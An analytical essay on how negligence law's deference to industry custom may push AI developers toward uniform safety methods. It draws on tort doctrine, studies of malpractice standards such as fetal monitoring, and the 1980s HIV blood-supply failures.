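Calfee and Craswell's argument that firms will take excessive care depends on a negligent firm paying for all the harm. Kahan and Grady object that it should pay only for the harm that the missing precaution would have prevented. Schwartz illustrates this with Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose a ten-foot fence is the sensible height but courts mistakenly demand eleven feet. An owner with a ten-foot fence pays only for harm from the few balls that pass between the two heights, since higher balls would have cleared an eleven-foot fence anyway. That costs less than the extra foot of fence, so the owner builds to ten feet despite the courts' mistake. Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle. But courts often ignore whether the precaution would have prevented the harm when that is hard to determine, as when a speeding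 driver hits someone who might have been hurt at a lawful speed too.

Birch, the hypothetical developer without message filters, had a causation defence of this kind. In the worked example, such a defence makes the new method cheaper if the common method would have stopped fewer than about 42 per cent of the new method's accidents. Unfortunately, the defence most benefits new methods that fail in the same situations as the common one. If a new method's failures are unrelated to those of the common method, the common method would have stopped about 99 in 100 of the new method's accidents. The defence is then worth almost nothing, even though methods with unrelated failures would keep developers from failing together.

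### Doctrinal feedback

What firms do to avoid liability can also change the standard that courts apply to them. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, illustrates this with a doctor who examines a swollen lymph node and is nearly certain that it is only infected. She orders an ultrasound she considers wasteful, in case a jury later disagrees. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes common practice and therefore part of reasonable care. A doctor who wants a margin of safety against liability now has to order a biopsy as well, and the process repeats.

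Gibson sets two conditions for this feedback. The legal standard has to refer to what people actually do, and their behaviour has to depart consistently from what the standard requires. Gibson imagines a speed limit that resets each day to the average speed of the previous day's traffic. If drivers habitually go slightly too fast, the limit creeps up, and if expensive speeding tickets make them drive too slowly, it creeps down.

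The amount of care can therefore fall as well as rise. Where skimping on precautions saves a lot of money and lawsuits rarely succeed, firms take less care than the law expects. Their lower level of care then becomes the custom, which lowers the legal standard. AI developers face pressure in both directions, since a catastrophic accident could bring enormous claims but delaying a release gives competitors a lead.

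The evidence rule weakens the feedback, because a jury that also weighs costs and benefits need not accept whatever custom has become. Gibson therefore studies medicine, where courts have deferred most to custom, and uses electronic fetal monitoring as the main example. Feedback may also never start in an industry where firms tolerate different levels of risk, since some will do too much and others too little.

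This theory concerns how much care people take, and it does not imply that their methods become alike. But a similar loop could affect methods if juries penalise firms more as their methods become more unusual. Suppose half the industry uses each of two methods, so there is no custom, and juries find negligence in 20 per cent of accidents with either. If one method fails 0.8 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, the first has the lower expected liability, at 0.16 against 0.20. Now suppose a few firms switch to the second method, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. The firms still using the first would look more unusual to a jury, and once their chance of a negligence finding passed 25 per cent, they would save on damages by switching too. Each switch would further raise the liability of those that remained, so the industry may converge on the more dangerous method.

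Developers can also conform by adding the common method to their own. Gibson's doctor still examines the patient after ordering the ultrasound. Birch could run message filters alongside its monitoring, so that no lawyer could ask why it had none. The filters would take money and engineers away from other work, but Birch and Alder would then share one layer of protection and keep their other layers different. Defensive conformity would reduce methodological diversity much less if firms mainly added the common method instead of replacing their own.

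### How the incentive reaches a company

Few executives will calculate expected liability to two decimal places, but witnesses, judges, insurers and lawyers can all bring the incentive to their attention.

Expert witnesses are easier to find for a method that many people use. Some American states apply the *Frye* test, which admits scientific testimony only if the relevant field generally accepts its basis. Parchomovsky and Stein argue that the test shuts out evidence in favour of new techniques. Federal courts and most states now use a more flexible test that treats general acceptance as one factor among several. Under that test, an innovator can usually get its expert heard but still has to explain why the field disagrees.

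A company also wants to win before trial, through summary judgment, which a judge can grant if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. An unusual method makes that harder because, under *Trimarco*, the case about the glass shower door, proof that a defendant ignored a customary precaution can be enough to take a case to the jury. Parchomovsky and Stein point to another doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, under which jurors may infer negligence from an unusual accident involving something the defendant controlled, without the injured person having to identify a particular careless act. A company that relied on novel technology has more difficulty resisting that inference than one that took the conventional precautions, so it faces pressure to settle.

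Settlements magnify the gap in verdicts. With harm of 100, a claim is worth 60 against the developer with the unusual method and 20 against the one with the common method, before legal costs. If a trial would cost the injured person 25, only the first developer is worth suing. Schwartz notes that a firm can reduce its liability by lowering a victim's chance of success until a lawsuit isn't worth bringing. This matters most for modest injuries, since the claims from a disaster with thousands of victims would easily cover the cost of a trial.

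Insurers could also push firms to conform. They price policies largely from past claims, and a new safety method has no claims history. An insurer can therefore charge more, refuse to cover the risk, or ask the developer to adopt the measures its other clients use. This is a prediction from how insurance works, and the effect on AI developers depends on how much insurance they buy.

Lawyers' advice to companies is easier to document. In *Negligence & AI*, Och, of the law firm Hogan Lovells, expects courts to piece together a standard of care for AI from industry practices, voluntary frameworks, companies' internal policies and expert testimony. Och stresses the value of recording risk assessments, tests, monitoring and responses to incidents, and advises companies to keep their policies realistic because a plaintiff can hold them to their public promises.

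Companies in older industries get similar advice. Trade Only Today, a boating trade publication, recommends following the voluntary engineering standards of the trade body ABYC, partly for "protecting yourself if a customer sues." Standards like these can specify particular parts and designs, but Och's advice concerns records and promises. A developer could follow all of it while using a safety technique that nobody else had tried. Och's advice would mainly discourage a company from promising more than its competitors do.

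### Why organisations grow alike without lawsuits

Sociologists explain conformity with much less emphasis on lawsuits. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations in the same field come to resemble one another through three pressures: coercive pressure from governments and from organisations that control resources, imitation of apparently successful peers when nobody is sure what works, and the influence of professionals, who learn the same ideas in training and take them from job to job. Any of these pressures can spread a practice even if it is ineffective.

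AI developers fit this description well. Nobody knows for certain how to make a very capable model safe, so developers have reason to imitate one another, and ideas spread easily through the small, homogeneous community of practitioners that Choi describes. If lawsuits were the main cause of conformity instead, it should be weaker where defendants have little to fear from a court and change when the legal standard changes.

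The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how common practices among organisations influence judges. After Congress passed broadly worded civil rights laws, American employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which personnel specialists spread from firm to firm. Judges came to treat these structures as signs that an employer had complied with the law, sometimes without examining whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed about a thousand federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew.

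This resembles Gibson's feedback, except that organisations' procedures shape the legal standard. The same could happen with safety frameworks. Developers write them, competitors copy the format, and a judge with no better measure accepts a complete framework as a sign of care. The framework could then protect a developer in court even if nobody had checked whether it prevented accidents.

### In defence of custom

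Conformity would be less worrying if custom were usually right. Epstein (1992) defends custom on roughly that basis in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*. As Gibson summarises the reasoning, people who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to consider each other's interests, so they tend to settle on efficient practices. A judge has worse information and less at stake. Landes and Posner, quoted in Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), make a related criticism of Judge Hand. They cannot see why a safety device worth far more to customers than it costs would not already be customary.

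Gibson replies that the conditions that let custom flourish also distort it. Custom matters most where the law is vague, and vague law leads people to take too much or too little care. Custom then preserves their mistakes, even if everyone behaved rationally.

The efficiency argument also assumes that the people at risk have some say. Gibson notes that Epstein and Posner both limit their defence of custom to disputes that arise from consensual arrangements. When the victims are strangers, every firm in an industry can save money by skipping a precaution, and no customer will complain. Hetcher (2004), in *Regulating the Rule of Custom to Create Safe Social Norms*, also considers it relevant whether a custom injures the people who follow it or third parties.

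AI accidents can harm both a developer's customers and people who have no contract with it. A business that buys access to a model can compare developers and demand protection in its contract, but the residents of a flooded neighbourhood cannot. The case for trusting developers' customs is therefore weakest for the large-scale misuse that safety frameworks mostly address. Even where Epstein is right about the quality of customs, courts that followed him and deferred more to custom would increase the pressure to conform.

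*The T.J. Hooper* gives firms a reason to depart from custom, since it allows a court to find an entire industry negligent for falling behind. In the worked example, the safer method becomes the cheaper one once the share of the common method's accidents in which juries find negligence rises from 20 per cent to more than 48 per cent. A single innovator can help raise that share, because people injured by its competitors can cite its method as proof that something better was available. But the tugs' owner could have bought a cheap and reliable radio. A jury would have more trouble finding developers negligent for omitting a technique that one competitor keeps secret, or that only its inventors have tested.

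Ordinary doctrine may already protect some innovators. In one article, Laakmann proposes special protection for innovative doctors. Reviewing it in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mark Geistfeld replied that courts already have a suitable rule outside medicine, under which a custom applies only to the circumstances it developed for. If a patient's needs differ significantly from the average patient's, a doctor should be able to defend a departure by showing that the custom does not fit, and might even be liable for following it.

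A developer whose model works very differently from its competitors' could use the same argument. It would not help a developer that has an ordinary model but believes it has found a better safeguard, because that developer would still have to prove the safeguard's merits to a jury after it has failed.

Henderson's *Tort vs. Technology* argues that American tort law is friendlier to new technology than its critics acknowledge. Courts generally shield innovations from strict liability outside product cases, and they judge negligence without the hindsight available at trial. These rules protect a firm from liability for risks that were hard to foresee, but they give less protection to developers whose models have well-known weaknesses such as jailbreaks.

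Henderson also concedes that uncertainty makes negligence work partly like strict liability, so careful firms sometimes lose. This could help an innovator, which is at a disadvantage because juries find it negligent more often than they do its competitors. If juries found negligence in half of all accidents regardless of method, the safer method in the example would again be cheaper, at 0.40 against 0.50.

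## What does medicine show about conforming to avoid lawsuits?

The best causal evidence on whether people conform to avoid lawsuits comes from medicine, because American states changed the legal standard for doctors at different times and hospitals recorded what the doctors did. Michael Frakes, a professor of law and economics at Duke University, and several co-authors wrote the strongest studies. These studies are relevant to the argument's second and third claims, that the law rewards conformity and that methods then converge.

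### From local custom to national custom

American courts once judged doctors under the locality rule, which required the care that other doctors in the same area customarily gave. Practice varied widely between regions, so doctors in one place might operate where doctors elsewhere would prescribe drugs. In the later twentieth century, many states replaced the locality rule with a national standard. Custom still defined the care a doctor owed, but a doctor in Mississippi was now held to the customary care of doctors across the country.

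Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used this change to test whether doctors follow the standard a court would apply to them. Frakes read cases and statutes to determine when each state switched, and used a federal survey of hospital discharges to measure how often doctors in each state performed various obstetric, cardiac and diagnostic procedures. Frakes then compared how the gap between a state's rate and the national rate changed in states that switched with how it changed over the same years in states that did not.

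Frakes found that after a state adopted a national standard, the gap between its treatment rates and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. For example, if doctors in a state gave a treatment to 10 patients in every 100 and the national figure was 20, the finding implies that the state's figure would rise to between 13 and 15. Frakes observed no associated change in patients' health.

This is a large response to a change in legal wording, though at least half of the gap remained. Frakes's design also addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, that medical journals and national training were making doctors more alike everywhere. Those influences would have narrowed the gap in states that kept the locality rule too. The design would mislead if doctors were already converging fastest in the states that switched.

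Estimates of the effects of malpractice reforms may also be biased because states adopted the reforms at different times. The usual statistical method partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, which is wrong if doctors in the early states are still adjusting. If they adjust gradually, however, the error would usually make the estimated effect too small. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of research on these reforms, calls for new work that removes the bias.

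### Surgeons and rural counties

The locality rule often applied to areas smaller than a state, so *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes, Frank and Seabury, 2015) repeated the test with county data. It found that local surgery rates moved towards the national rate after a state adopted a national standard, and that rural counties moved more. In counties that began with below-average surgery rates, surgery rose by roughly 9 per cent.

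Doctors already working in those counties might have started to operate more, or surgeons might have moved in. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* (Frakes, Frank and Seabury, 2017) examined the second explanation using counts of doctors from 1977 to 2005, when 16 states adopted national standards. In counties with low surgery rates, the proportion of doctors who were surgeons rose by a little over 2 per cent after the switch, and by about 6 per cent in the most rural counties. The researchers think both explanations hold. A legal standard can therefore spread a method by changing whom hospitals recruit as well as how their existing doctors practise.

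The effect went in only one direction. Surgeons did not leave counties with high surgery rates when those counties came under a national standard that called for less surgery than local doctors were used to.

### Which reforms raised quality

Convergence could help patients if it raised poor doctors to the level of the rest. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, tested this using data from 1979 to 2008 on four measures: deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures; hospital stays that good outpatient care would have avoided; cancer screening rates; and injuries to mothers during childbirth.

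They compared two kinds of reform. The first is a cap on damages, which limits what a patient who wins a lawsuit can recover for pain and suffering but leaves the standard of care alone. Caps had almost no effect on any measure. Within the range of plausible estimates, going without a cap lowered hospital deaths from the selected conditions by at most 2 per cent.

Changes to the standard itself had much larger effects. Moving to a national standard requires better care from doctors where local quality is below the national level and allows worse care where it is above. Quality rose substantially towards the new standard where the law began to require better care, but it did not fall where the law began to allow worse care.

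Frakes and Jena criticize earlier researchers for discussing liability "pressure" without asking "pressure to do what?" In later work on surgeons, Frakes and colleagues compare a damages cap to a smaller fine for speeding, and a new standard of care to a different speed limit. Doctors have good reason to care more about the standard than the cap. Their insurers pay the damages and generally don't base premiums on an individual doctor's claims record, so a cap saves most doctors little.

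The improvement in quality can be consistent with Frakes's earlier finding that convergence left patients' health unchanged, because the two studies measured different things. A higher rate of cancer screening is clearly better, but two regions can perform an operation at very different rates without either rate being right. If neither the local nor the national rate was better for patients, moving from one to the other would not change their health.

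### Doing more and doing the same

These studies let us separate two responses to lawsuits that people often treat as one. Defensive medicine means ordering extra tests and procedures to lower the risk of being sued, whereas defensive conformity only requires matching what other doctors do. Defensive medicine may make a doctor unusually cautious, but a doctor who conforms will drop a precaution if nobody else takes it.

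Conforming to custom and a general fear of lawsuits lead to the same treatment where common practice is more intensive than a doctor would choose, so either could explain the extra surgery in low-surgery counties. Ending the locality rule may also have made suing easier. Frakes explains in an appendix to the 2013 study that the traditional rule required patients to use local doctors as witnesses, and few doctors want to testify against their neighbours. A reform that let in outside experts would increase the general fear of lawsuits as well as change the custom doctors are held to.

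Counties and states that started above the national level provide a better test, because conforming there means doing less. The evidence from them is mixed. Surgeons did not move away, and high-quality doctors kept up their quality, which is not what we would expect if doctors simply conformed. But surgeons have homes and established practices, and doctors who give good care have reasons other than lawsuits to continue. Doctors may improve when the standard is above their current practice but change little when it is below.

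Caps on malpractice damages provide a rough test of defensive medicine, since a doctor who orders extra tests out of fear should order fewer when lawsuits are less of a threat. Researchers disagree about the results. In a Chicago law review article, Frakes describes the connection between liability and health spending as weak, and attributes this partly to courts' deference to custom, which financial and other influences have already shaped. Courtemanche and Garuccio interpret the evidence as showing that caps reduce the quantity of services, except diagnostic tests and obstetrics, without harming patients. These exceptions are surprising because tests and caesareans are the usual examples of defensive medicine.

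Conformity matters more than added precautions to the worry about identical methods, because a profession in which everyone adds precautions might still use many different ones. Frakes's results show doctors moving towards the average rate of familiar procedures, but they do not cover decisions about whether to use something new. A Jotwell review therefore goes a little too far in treating them as confirming that doctors may give up non-customary treatments to shield themselves from liability.

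### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

Childbirth shows in more detail how the legal standard affects the response to new information. A woman who has had one caesarean can have another or attempt a vaginal birth, which carries a risk of about 0.5 per cent that the uterus will rupture. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued guidance on these births in 1994 and tightened it twice. According to *A survey of access to trial of labor in California hospitals*, in 1998 the College limited attempts to women with one or two earlier caesareans. In 1999 it required a doctor who could perform a caesarean to be "immediately available," where the earlier wording was "readily available," and called for anaesthesia in the hospital around the clock.

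The share of women with an earlier caesarean who gave birth vaginally fell from 28 per cent in 1996 to 8 per cent in 2010. Over the same years the overall caesarean rate rose from 21 per cent to 32.8 per cent.

Cox (2011), in *Providers' perspectives on the vaginal birth after cesarean guidelines in Florida*, interviewed 11 obstetricians, 12 midwives and a hospital administrator and found that fear of liability was a central reason for avoiding vaginal birth after a cesarean. Fewer than 1 per cent of women in Florida with a previous cesarean gave birth vaginally. Statistical work suggests that liability plays a smaller role. *Relationship Between Malpractice Litigation Pressure and Rates of Cesarean Section* (Yang, Mello and colleagues, 2009) compared states over time using birth records and concluded that liability pressure affected how doctors delivered babies, but only slightly.

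Both findings can be right. A comparison between states measures only the effect of differences in their legal climates. National guidance reached every state at once, so if it made vaginal births harder to defend everywhere, much of its effect would not show up as a difference between states.

Mushinski and Zahran (2026) used American birth records from 1990 to 2002 to ask whether doctors responded differently to the College's changing guidance depending on whether their state's legal standard was based on local or national custom. They took the classification of states from Frakes's 2013 data, so any mistakes in it would affect both studies. Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* summarises their study.

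Doctors held to a national standard were less likely to adopt an innovation before it became standard practice nationwide, and more likely to adopt it afterwards. This is because national custom tends to change only once strong evidence has accumulated, while a local standard leaves doctors more room to act on early results. Damages caps may have moderated these effects.

This result comes closest to matching the prediction that legal standards hold back unusual methods. But the same standard that first delayed a new practice later sped up its spread. A profession under a national standard would then spend less time using old and new methods side by side, which is when doctors can most easily compare them.

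In a dissertation at Emory University, Huang found that liability pressure may also encourage doctors to take up new information about these births and adopt a low-risk style. This is useful when the information is right and the low-risk style is safer for the patient as well as the doctor.

### Electronic fetal monitoring

Doctors can also keep using a common method long after trials have found that it does not work as hoped. An electronic fetal monitor records a baby's heart rate continuously during labour. The older method, auscultation, is to listen at intervals with a stethoscope. Both are meant to reveal a shortage of oxygen in time for doctors to deliver the baby before its brain is damaged.

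Gibson, whose account runs to 2008, explains that doctors abandoned early plans for a trial because they were so confident in the machines that they thought it unethical to deny monitoring to a control group. The researcher who ran the first randomised trial, in 1976, wanted figures to persuade reluctant mothers. To his surprise, monitoring did not improve outcomes.

Nearly all later trials found that monitoring was no better than auscultation at preventing death or lasting injury. It did reduce seizures in newborns, but preliminary follow-up studies found that those seizures caused no lasting impairment. Two studies led by the same researcher reported fewer deaths with monitoring. One was heavily criticized for its design, and the other's result would have lost statistical significance with one fewer death in the comparison group.

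Fetal monitoring consistently increased caesareans and other operative deliveries. One study estimated that doctors would carry out 2,324 needless interventions for every one that might prevent a case of cerebral palsy. Yet the use of monitors kept growing as this evidence came in.

| Year | Use of electronic monitoring in the United States | Evidence and legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About 1,000 machines | No randomised trial |
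| 1976 | 99% of teaching hospitals own one | First randomised trial finds no benefit |
| 1980 | 43% of births | A year later, an Oklahoma doctor faces a $2 million award for not using a monitor |
| 1988 | 62% of births | Medical writers already call monitoring the accepted standard of care |
| 1992 | Almost 75% of births | Trials still find no fewer deaths or lasting injuries |
| 2002 | 85% of births | Monitoring is the most common obstetric procedure |

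Gibson acknowledges that the law was not the only reason electronic fetal monitoring spread. Doctors had long believed that injuries during labour caused most cerebral palsy, so continuous information seemed obviously better than occasional listening. Manufacturers marketed the machines, and *Life* magazine ran an admiring article in 1969. Monitors also let staff watch several labours from a distance, while listening requires someone at the bedside. Much of the growth before 1980 may have had little to do with courts.

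The evidence for a legal cause is stronger after that. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, reviewed the trials and concluded that doctors kept using monitors at least partly because of liability concerns. Some doctors who publicly favoured auscultation admitted that they would go on using monitors. After two professional bodies approved auscultation for low-risk births, one of the pioneers of monitoring argued in 1985 that the danger of lawsuits was a reason to reject their advice.

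Fetal monitoring began as defensive medicine and became a way of conforming to what courts expected. A doctor who used a monitor in 1972 was doing more than the law required, but by 1988 a court would expect one, and a doctor who used a stethoscope instead would have to justify the choice. In theory, that doctor could defend it as the practice of a respectable minority. Gibson reports that commentators thought this argument plausible but doubted that it would reassure a doctor facing a jury over an injured baby.

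Two features of the case matter for other industries. A monitor leaves a paper record, which lawyers for both sides can use. A 2001 *British Medical Journal* article blamed litigation for slowing a return to auscultation, partly because the tracing had become an important legal document. English law protects a doctor who follows a responsible minority, so the value of having a record may explain more there than a fear of departing from custom. Skills also disappear. By the time Gibson wrote, the newest staff had probably never learned auscultation properly, and a hospital that wanted to change back would have had to retrain them.

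Gibson also checked whether doctors then went further and added something to monitoring to stay ahead of the new standard. Candidates included sensors that measure the baby's oxygen and equipment that analyses the heart's electrical activity. But researchers tested these in randomised trials before hospitals had bought them widely, and by 2008 they still had not spread. Doctors may have learned from the first episode.

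### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Whether doctors conform depends on how they expect jurors to judge them, and jurors can now compare a doctor's decision with an AI's recommendation as well as with custom. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might use that comparison. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, each participant read one of four short stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants then judged the doctor's liability.

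According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, a doctor whom an AI system advised to give standard care reduced the risk of liability by accepting the advice. A doctor who rejected advice to give nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection, so jurors were not considering custom alone.

This result is more encouraging for innovators than the verdicts of Prentice and Koehler's mock juries. The doctor in the AI study had a recommendation before choosing, so an independent opinion obtained in advance may offset some of the disadvantage of doing something unusual. However, the participants read brief stories online and did not deliberate with other jurors or hear a lawyer attack the AI system.

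*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in other countries. It tested whether the American pattern extends to legal systems in which court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability. As the title indicates, the paper concludes that following AI advice can lower a doctor's risk of malpractice liability.

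This protection could create a new kind of uniformity. If jurors treat following AI advice as a sign of care, and most hospitals buy the same one or two systems, doctors will have a legal reason to follow the same recommendations, even when those differ from customary practice.

### What carries over to AI developers

The professional rule protected many of these doctors if they followed custom. Developers under the evidence rule have no such guarantee, so the pull towards common practice should be weaker for them than the one Frakes measured. But medical law also often protects doctors who follow a practice accepted by a respectable minority of the profession. A developer that has invented its own safety method lacks that protection, which may strengthen the pull.

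Medicine also has far more practitioners than AI has frontier developers. Frakes could measure convergence because many thousands of doctors worked under different state laws at the same time. The few frontier developers offer the same models across the country, so they cannot defend their differences as local custom. They are in roughly the position of doctors under a national standard, who were slower to use methods that were not yet common practice. Unlike a single doctor, though, a large developer that adopts a new safeguard changes what a substantial part of its industry does.

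The harm also depends on the number of practitioners. Even when nearly every hospital used fetal monitors, a misleading reading in one delivery room did not cause an error in the next. The medical studies measure whether doctors practise more alike and whether average results improve. They include no case of an attacker who finds one weakness and exploits it everywhere on the same day.

Lawsuits are much more common in medicine than in AI development. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* reports that 74 per cent of American obstetricians and gynaecologists have faced a malpractice claim by the age of 45, as have 55 per cent of doctors in internal medicine. AI developers have only begun to face claims over what their models do. This difference may matter less than it seems, because research collected by Gibson found that being sued has little effect on how a doctor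 practises, while the litigation record of the doctor's specialty has more. A few well-publicised verdicts could therefore influence developers that have never been sued. Developers may also be more sensitive than doctors to the size of those verdicts, to the extent that they pay them from their own funds.

Researchers could test whether fetal monitoring worked because births are frequent, hospitals can count deaths and cases of cerebral palsy, and women can be randomly assigned to one method or the other. AI developers can similarly test jailbreak filters by running the same attacks against a model with and without them, but they cannot run such a test for a disaster that has never happened. If every developer used a safeguard that was useless against such a disaster, they would have no equivalent of the 1976 trial to reveal this. Even after that trial, obstetricians kept using their monitors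 for decades.

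## What do engineering and other safety industries show?

In at least three industries outside ordinary medical practice, organisations that relied on the same safeguard were exposed to the same weakness. American blood banks failed to keep HIV out of transfusions in the early 1980s. Carmakers strengthened the side of the car that a crash test measured and often neglected the other side. In July 2024, a faulty update to one security program disabled millions of computers. Fear of lawsuits does not seem to have been the main cause of the uniformity in any of these cases, though it played some part among the blood banks.

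### What the blood banks could have done

In 1982, non-profit blood banks in the United States collected blood from volunteers and supplied hospitals. The Red Cross alone collected about half of the total. Commercial plasma companies mostly paid their donors, and pooled plasma from thousands of people at a time to make clotting concentrate for patients with haemophilia.

That July, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US agency that tracks disease, reported that three people with haemophilia had the immune disorder soon named AIDS. In December it reported a case in a baby who had received transfusions. Nobody had yet identified the virus, so blood banks couldn't test for it. On January 4, 1983, the CDC brought more than 200 people to a meeting in Atlanta, where its scientists proposed two precautions. Blood banks could ask male donors whether they had had sex with men, since about 70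 per cent of the reported cases were in gay men. They could also use a surrogate test, which looks for something that tends to accompany a disease. Many people with AIDS had previously had hepatitis B, so banks could discard blood containing a particular hepatitis antibody.

People at the meeting disagreed about how well the surrogate test would work. The CDC said it would catch 90 per cent of donors with AIDS, while other studies suggested 25 to 40 per cent. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, criticized both figures. The inquiry found no published data behind the CDC's number. The lower estimates came from studies of groups at high risk of AIDS, which understated how often carriers had the antibody because only some members of those groups carried the virus. The CDC did not publish a good study until 1985, only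 months before a direct test for HIV became available. That study found the antibody in 62 per cent of donors whose blood had been linked to AIDS.

Estimates of the test's cost ran from $2.50 to $12 per donation, and blood banks expected to lose more than 5 per cent of their volunteers because of it.

Nine days after the meeting, the three organisations that represented most blood banks issued a joint statement recommending that donors be asked about symptoms of AIDS and contact with AIDS patients. The statement did not recommend the surrogate test, and it called questions about sexual preference "inappropriate." The recommendations the FDA sent to blood banks in March closely followed what the banks had already agreed.

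The plasma companies were stricter about donors. In December 1982, Alpha Therapeutics began excluding men who had had sex with men, drug users and people who had been to Haiti, and its competitors introduced similar screening questions within months.

One blood bank, Stanford University's, also departed from other banks' practice on testing. From July 1983, it screened donations with a different surrogate test, which measured the balance between two types of immune cell. Over two years it tested 33,831 donations and discarded 586. Its researchers later tested the discarded blood for HIV and found about 11 infected donations, or roughly one in every 53 discarded. Hospitals usually split a donation among three patients, so the test may have protected 33 people. These figures count only the infected blood that the test caught, so they do not show how much it missed.

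HIV eventually infected more than half of the 16,000 haemophiliacs in the United States and more than 12,000 people who had received transfusions, according to the Institute of Medicine. Questioning donors or using the hepatitis test in January 1983 would probably have reduced those numbers, though the inquiry could not determine by how much.

The haemophilia figure makes it hard to draw a simple lesson about variety. Plasma companies screened donors more strictly than blood banks did, yet the companies' customers fared far worse. Many patients were probably infected before anyone suspected the danger, but the production method also mattered. One infected donor could contaminate a batch made from the plasma of 20,000 people or more, while a contaminated unit of whole blood reached only a few patients.

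None of the plasma companies heated their American clotting concentrates until 1983 and 1984 either, although manufacturers had heated some other blood products to kill viruses since the late 1940s. The inquiry judged that the companies might have developed heat treatment before 1980 to deal with hepatitis, which they knew their products spread. Heating cost more, and some people feared that it would make patients' bodies resist the concentrates. Neither doctors nor the government pressed the companies to try harder.

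### Why the banks moved together

The inquiry checked three explanations for the weak response against documents and interviews. It found support for two: people disagreed about the costs and benefits of each precaution, and political and organisational pressures discouraged action. It could not support the third, that "inappropriate incentives" had prevented reasonable decisions. Fear of lawsuits would fit best under this third explanation.

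The pressures it did find had little to do with courts. Blood banks feared shortages and did not want to ask volunteers intrusive questions. Gay organisations objected that excluding gay men would be discriminatory. FDA officials doubted the CDC's competence, partly because the CDC had urged mass vaccination in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The FDA also preferred to regulate by consensus, and the advisory committee it relied on included representatives of the organisations it regulated.

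The decision-makers also underestimated the danger, partly because they assumed that AIDS developed within a year or two of infection. In June 1983 the three blood bank organisations put the risk at about one case per million patients transfused. Herbert Perkins, the medical director of San Francisco's main blood bank, later said in court papers that the risk of infection from a transfusion may have been as high as 1 in 100 early that year.

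Some documents do mention the law. Joseph Bove, who chaired both the FDA's advisory committee and a blood bank association's committee on infections, reported to the association in January 1983. He did not want the banks to do anything that society, "or legal authorities," might interpret as agreeing that blood could spread AIDS. He worried that taking a precaution would look like admitting a danger, and his reasoning did not involve custom. This kind of worry discourages any organisation from moving first.

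Among the plasma companies, liability may have had the opposite effect. The Institute of Medicine suggests that Alpha questioned donors partly to protect itself from product liability, and that its competitors followed because they did not want their products to look less safe. But 47 states had passed blood shield laws, which exempted blood and blood products from strict liability. Any remaining fear of lawsuits was mostly fear of negligence claims, and it coexisted with strict screening in one branch of the industry and lax screening in the other.

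The plasma companies also acted together when it suited them. In December 1983, when an FDA official wanted them to adopt the hepatitis test, they proposed a task force to study it. One of the companies, Cutter Biological, recorded in an internal memo that they had all agreed on this proposal the evening before, and described the task force as "a delaying tactic." Yet Cutter's executives also recommended adopting the test as soon as possible, without telling the others, to gain a competitive advantage. Companies that expect customers to reward safety have a reason to break such an agreement. Blood banks faced less competitive pressure, since many were the only supplier in their area.

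The episode ended after scientists developed tests for HIV. The FDA licensed the first ones in March 1985, and blood banks began using them. In 1986 and 1987 the banks adopted two surrogate tests for a form of hepatitis that nobody could yet test for directly, including the hepatitis B antibody test that most had refused to use against AIDS. By then they had seen the harm that waiting could do, and patients had begun to sue, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and liability.

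### Custom as a defence

The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that by November 1990 patients and their families had filed about 200 lawsuits over AIDS from contaminated blood products. The blood banks usually argued in defence that they had done what other blood banks did. Two appeals courts ruled on that defence in 1992 and reached opposite results.

Michael Osborn, a newborn in California, caught HIV in February 1983 from blood he received during heart surgery. His parents sued Irwin Memorial Blood Bank, where Perkins was medical director, because it had not used the hepatitis test and had been slow to question donors. A jury awarded the family $750,000, but the trial judge set aside the negligence finding and reduced the award. The only remaining claim was that a receptionist had wrongly told the parents they could not reserve donations for their son.

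In *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank* (1992), the California Court of Appeal agreed that Irwin had not been negligent, and ordered a new trial of the claim about the receptionist. Qualified experts had testified that Irwin should have done more. But no blood bank in the country was using the hepatitis test against AIDS in early 1983, and Irwin was ahead of most in questioning donors. It had started asking about sexual orientation on February 8, when the industry's joint statement still advised against it. The judges said the family was in effect claiming that the entire profession was negligent, and called that "untenable."

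They defended this deference by criticising *Helling*, the glaucoma case. They noted that later research had found no convincing evidence that routine screening was cost-effective even for patients over 40, whom doctors already tested. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, though three justices wanted to. The California Court of Appeal later applied the same rule to another claim over Irwin's testing.

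In the Colorado case, Susie Quintana received infected plasma in May 1983 during surgery for a gunshot wound. The trial judge stopped her experts from testifying that the whole industry's precautions were inadequate. He told the jurors that negligence meant falling below the standard of other establishments in the industry, and they found for the blood bank.

In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), the Colorado Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Like the California court, it held the blood bank to a professional standard, but it ruled that following the profession's custom created only a presumption of care. A patient could overcome that presumption with expert evidence that the custom lacked readily available safeguards that would have given substantially more protection.

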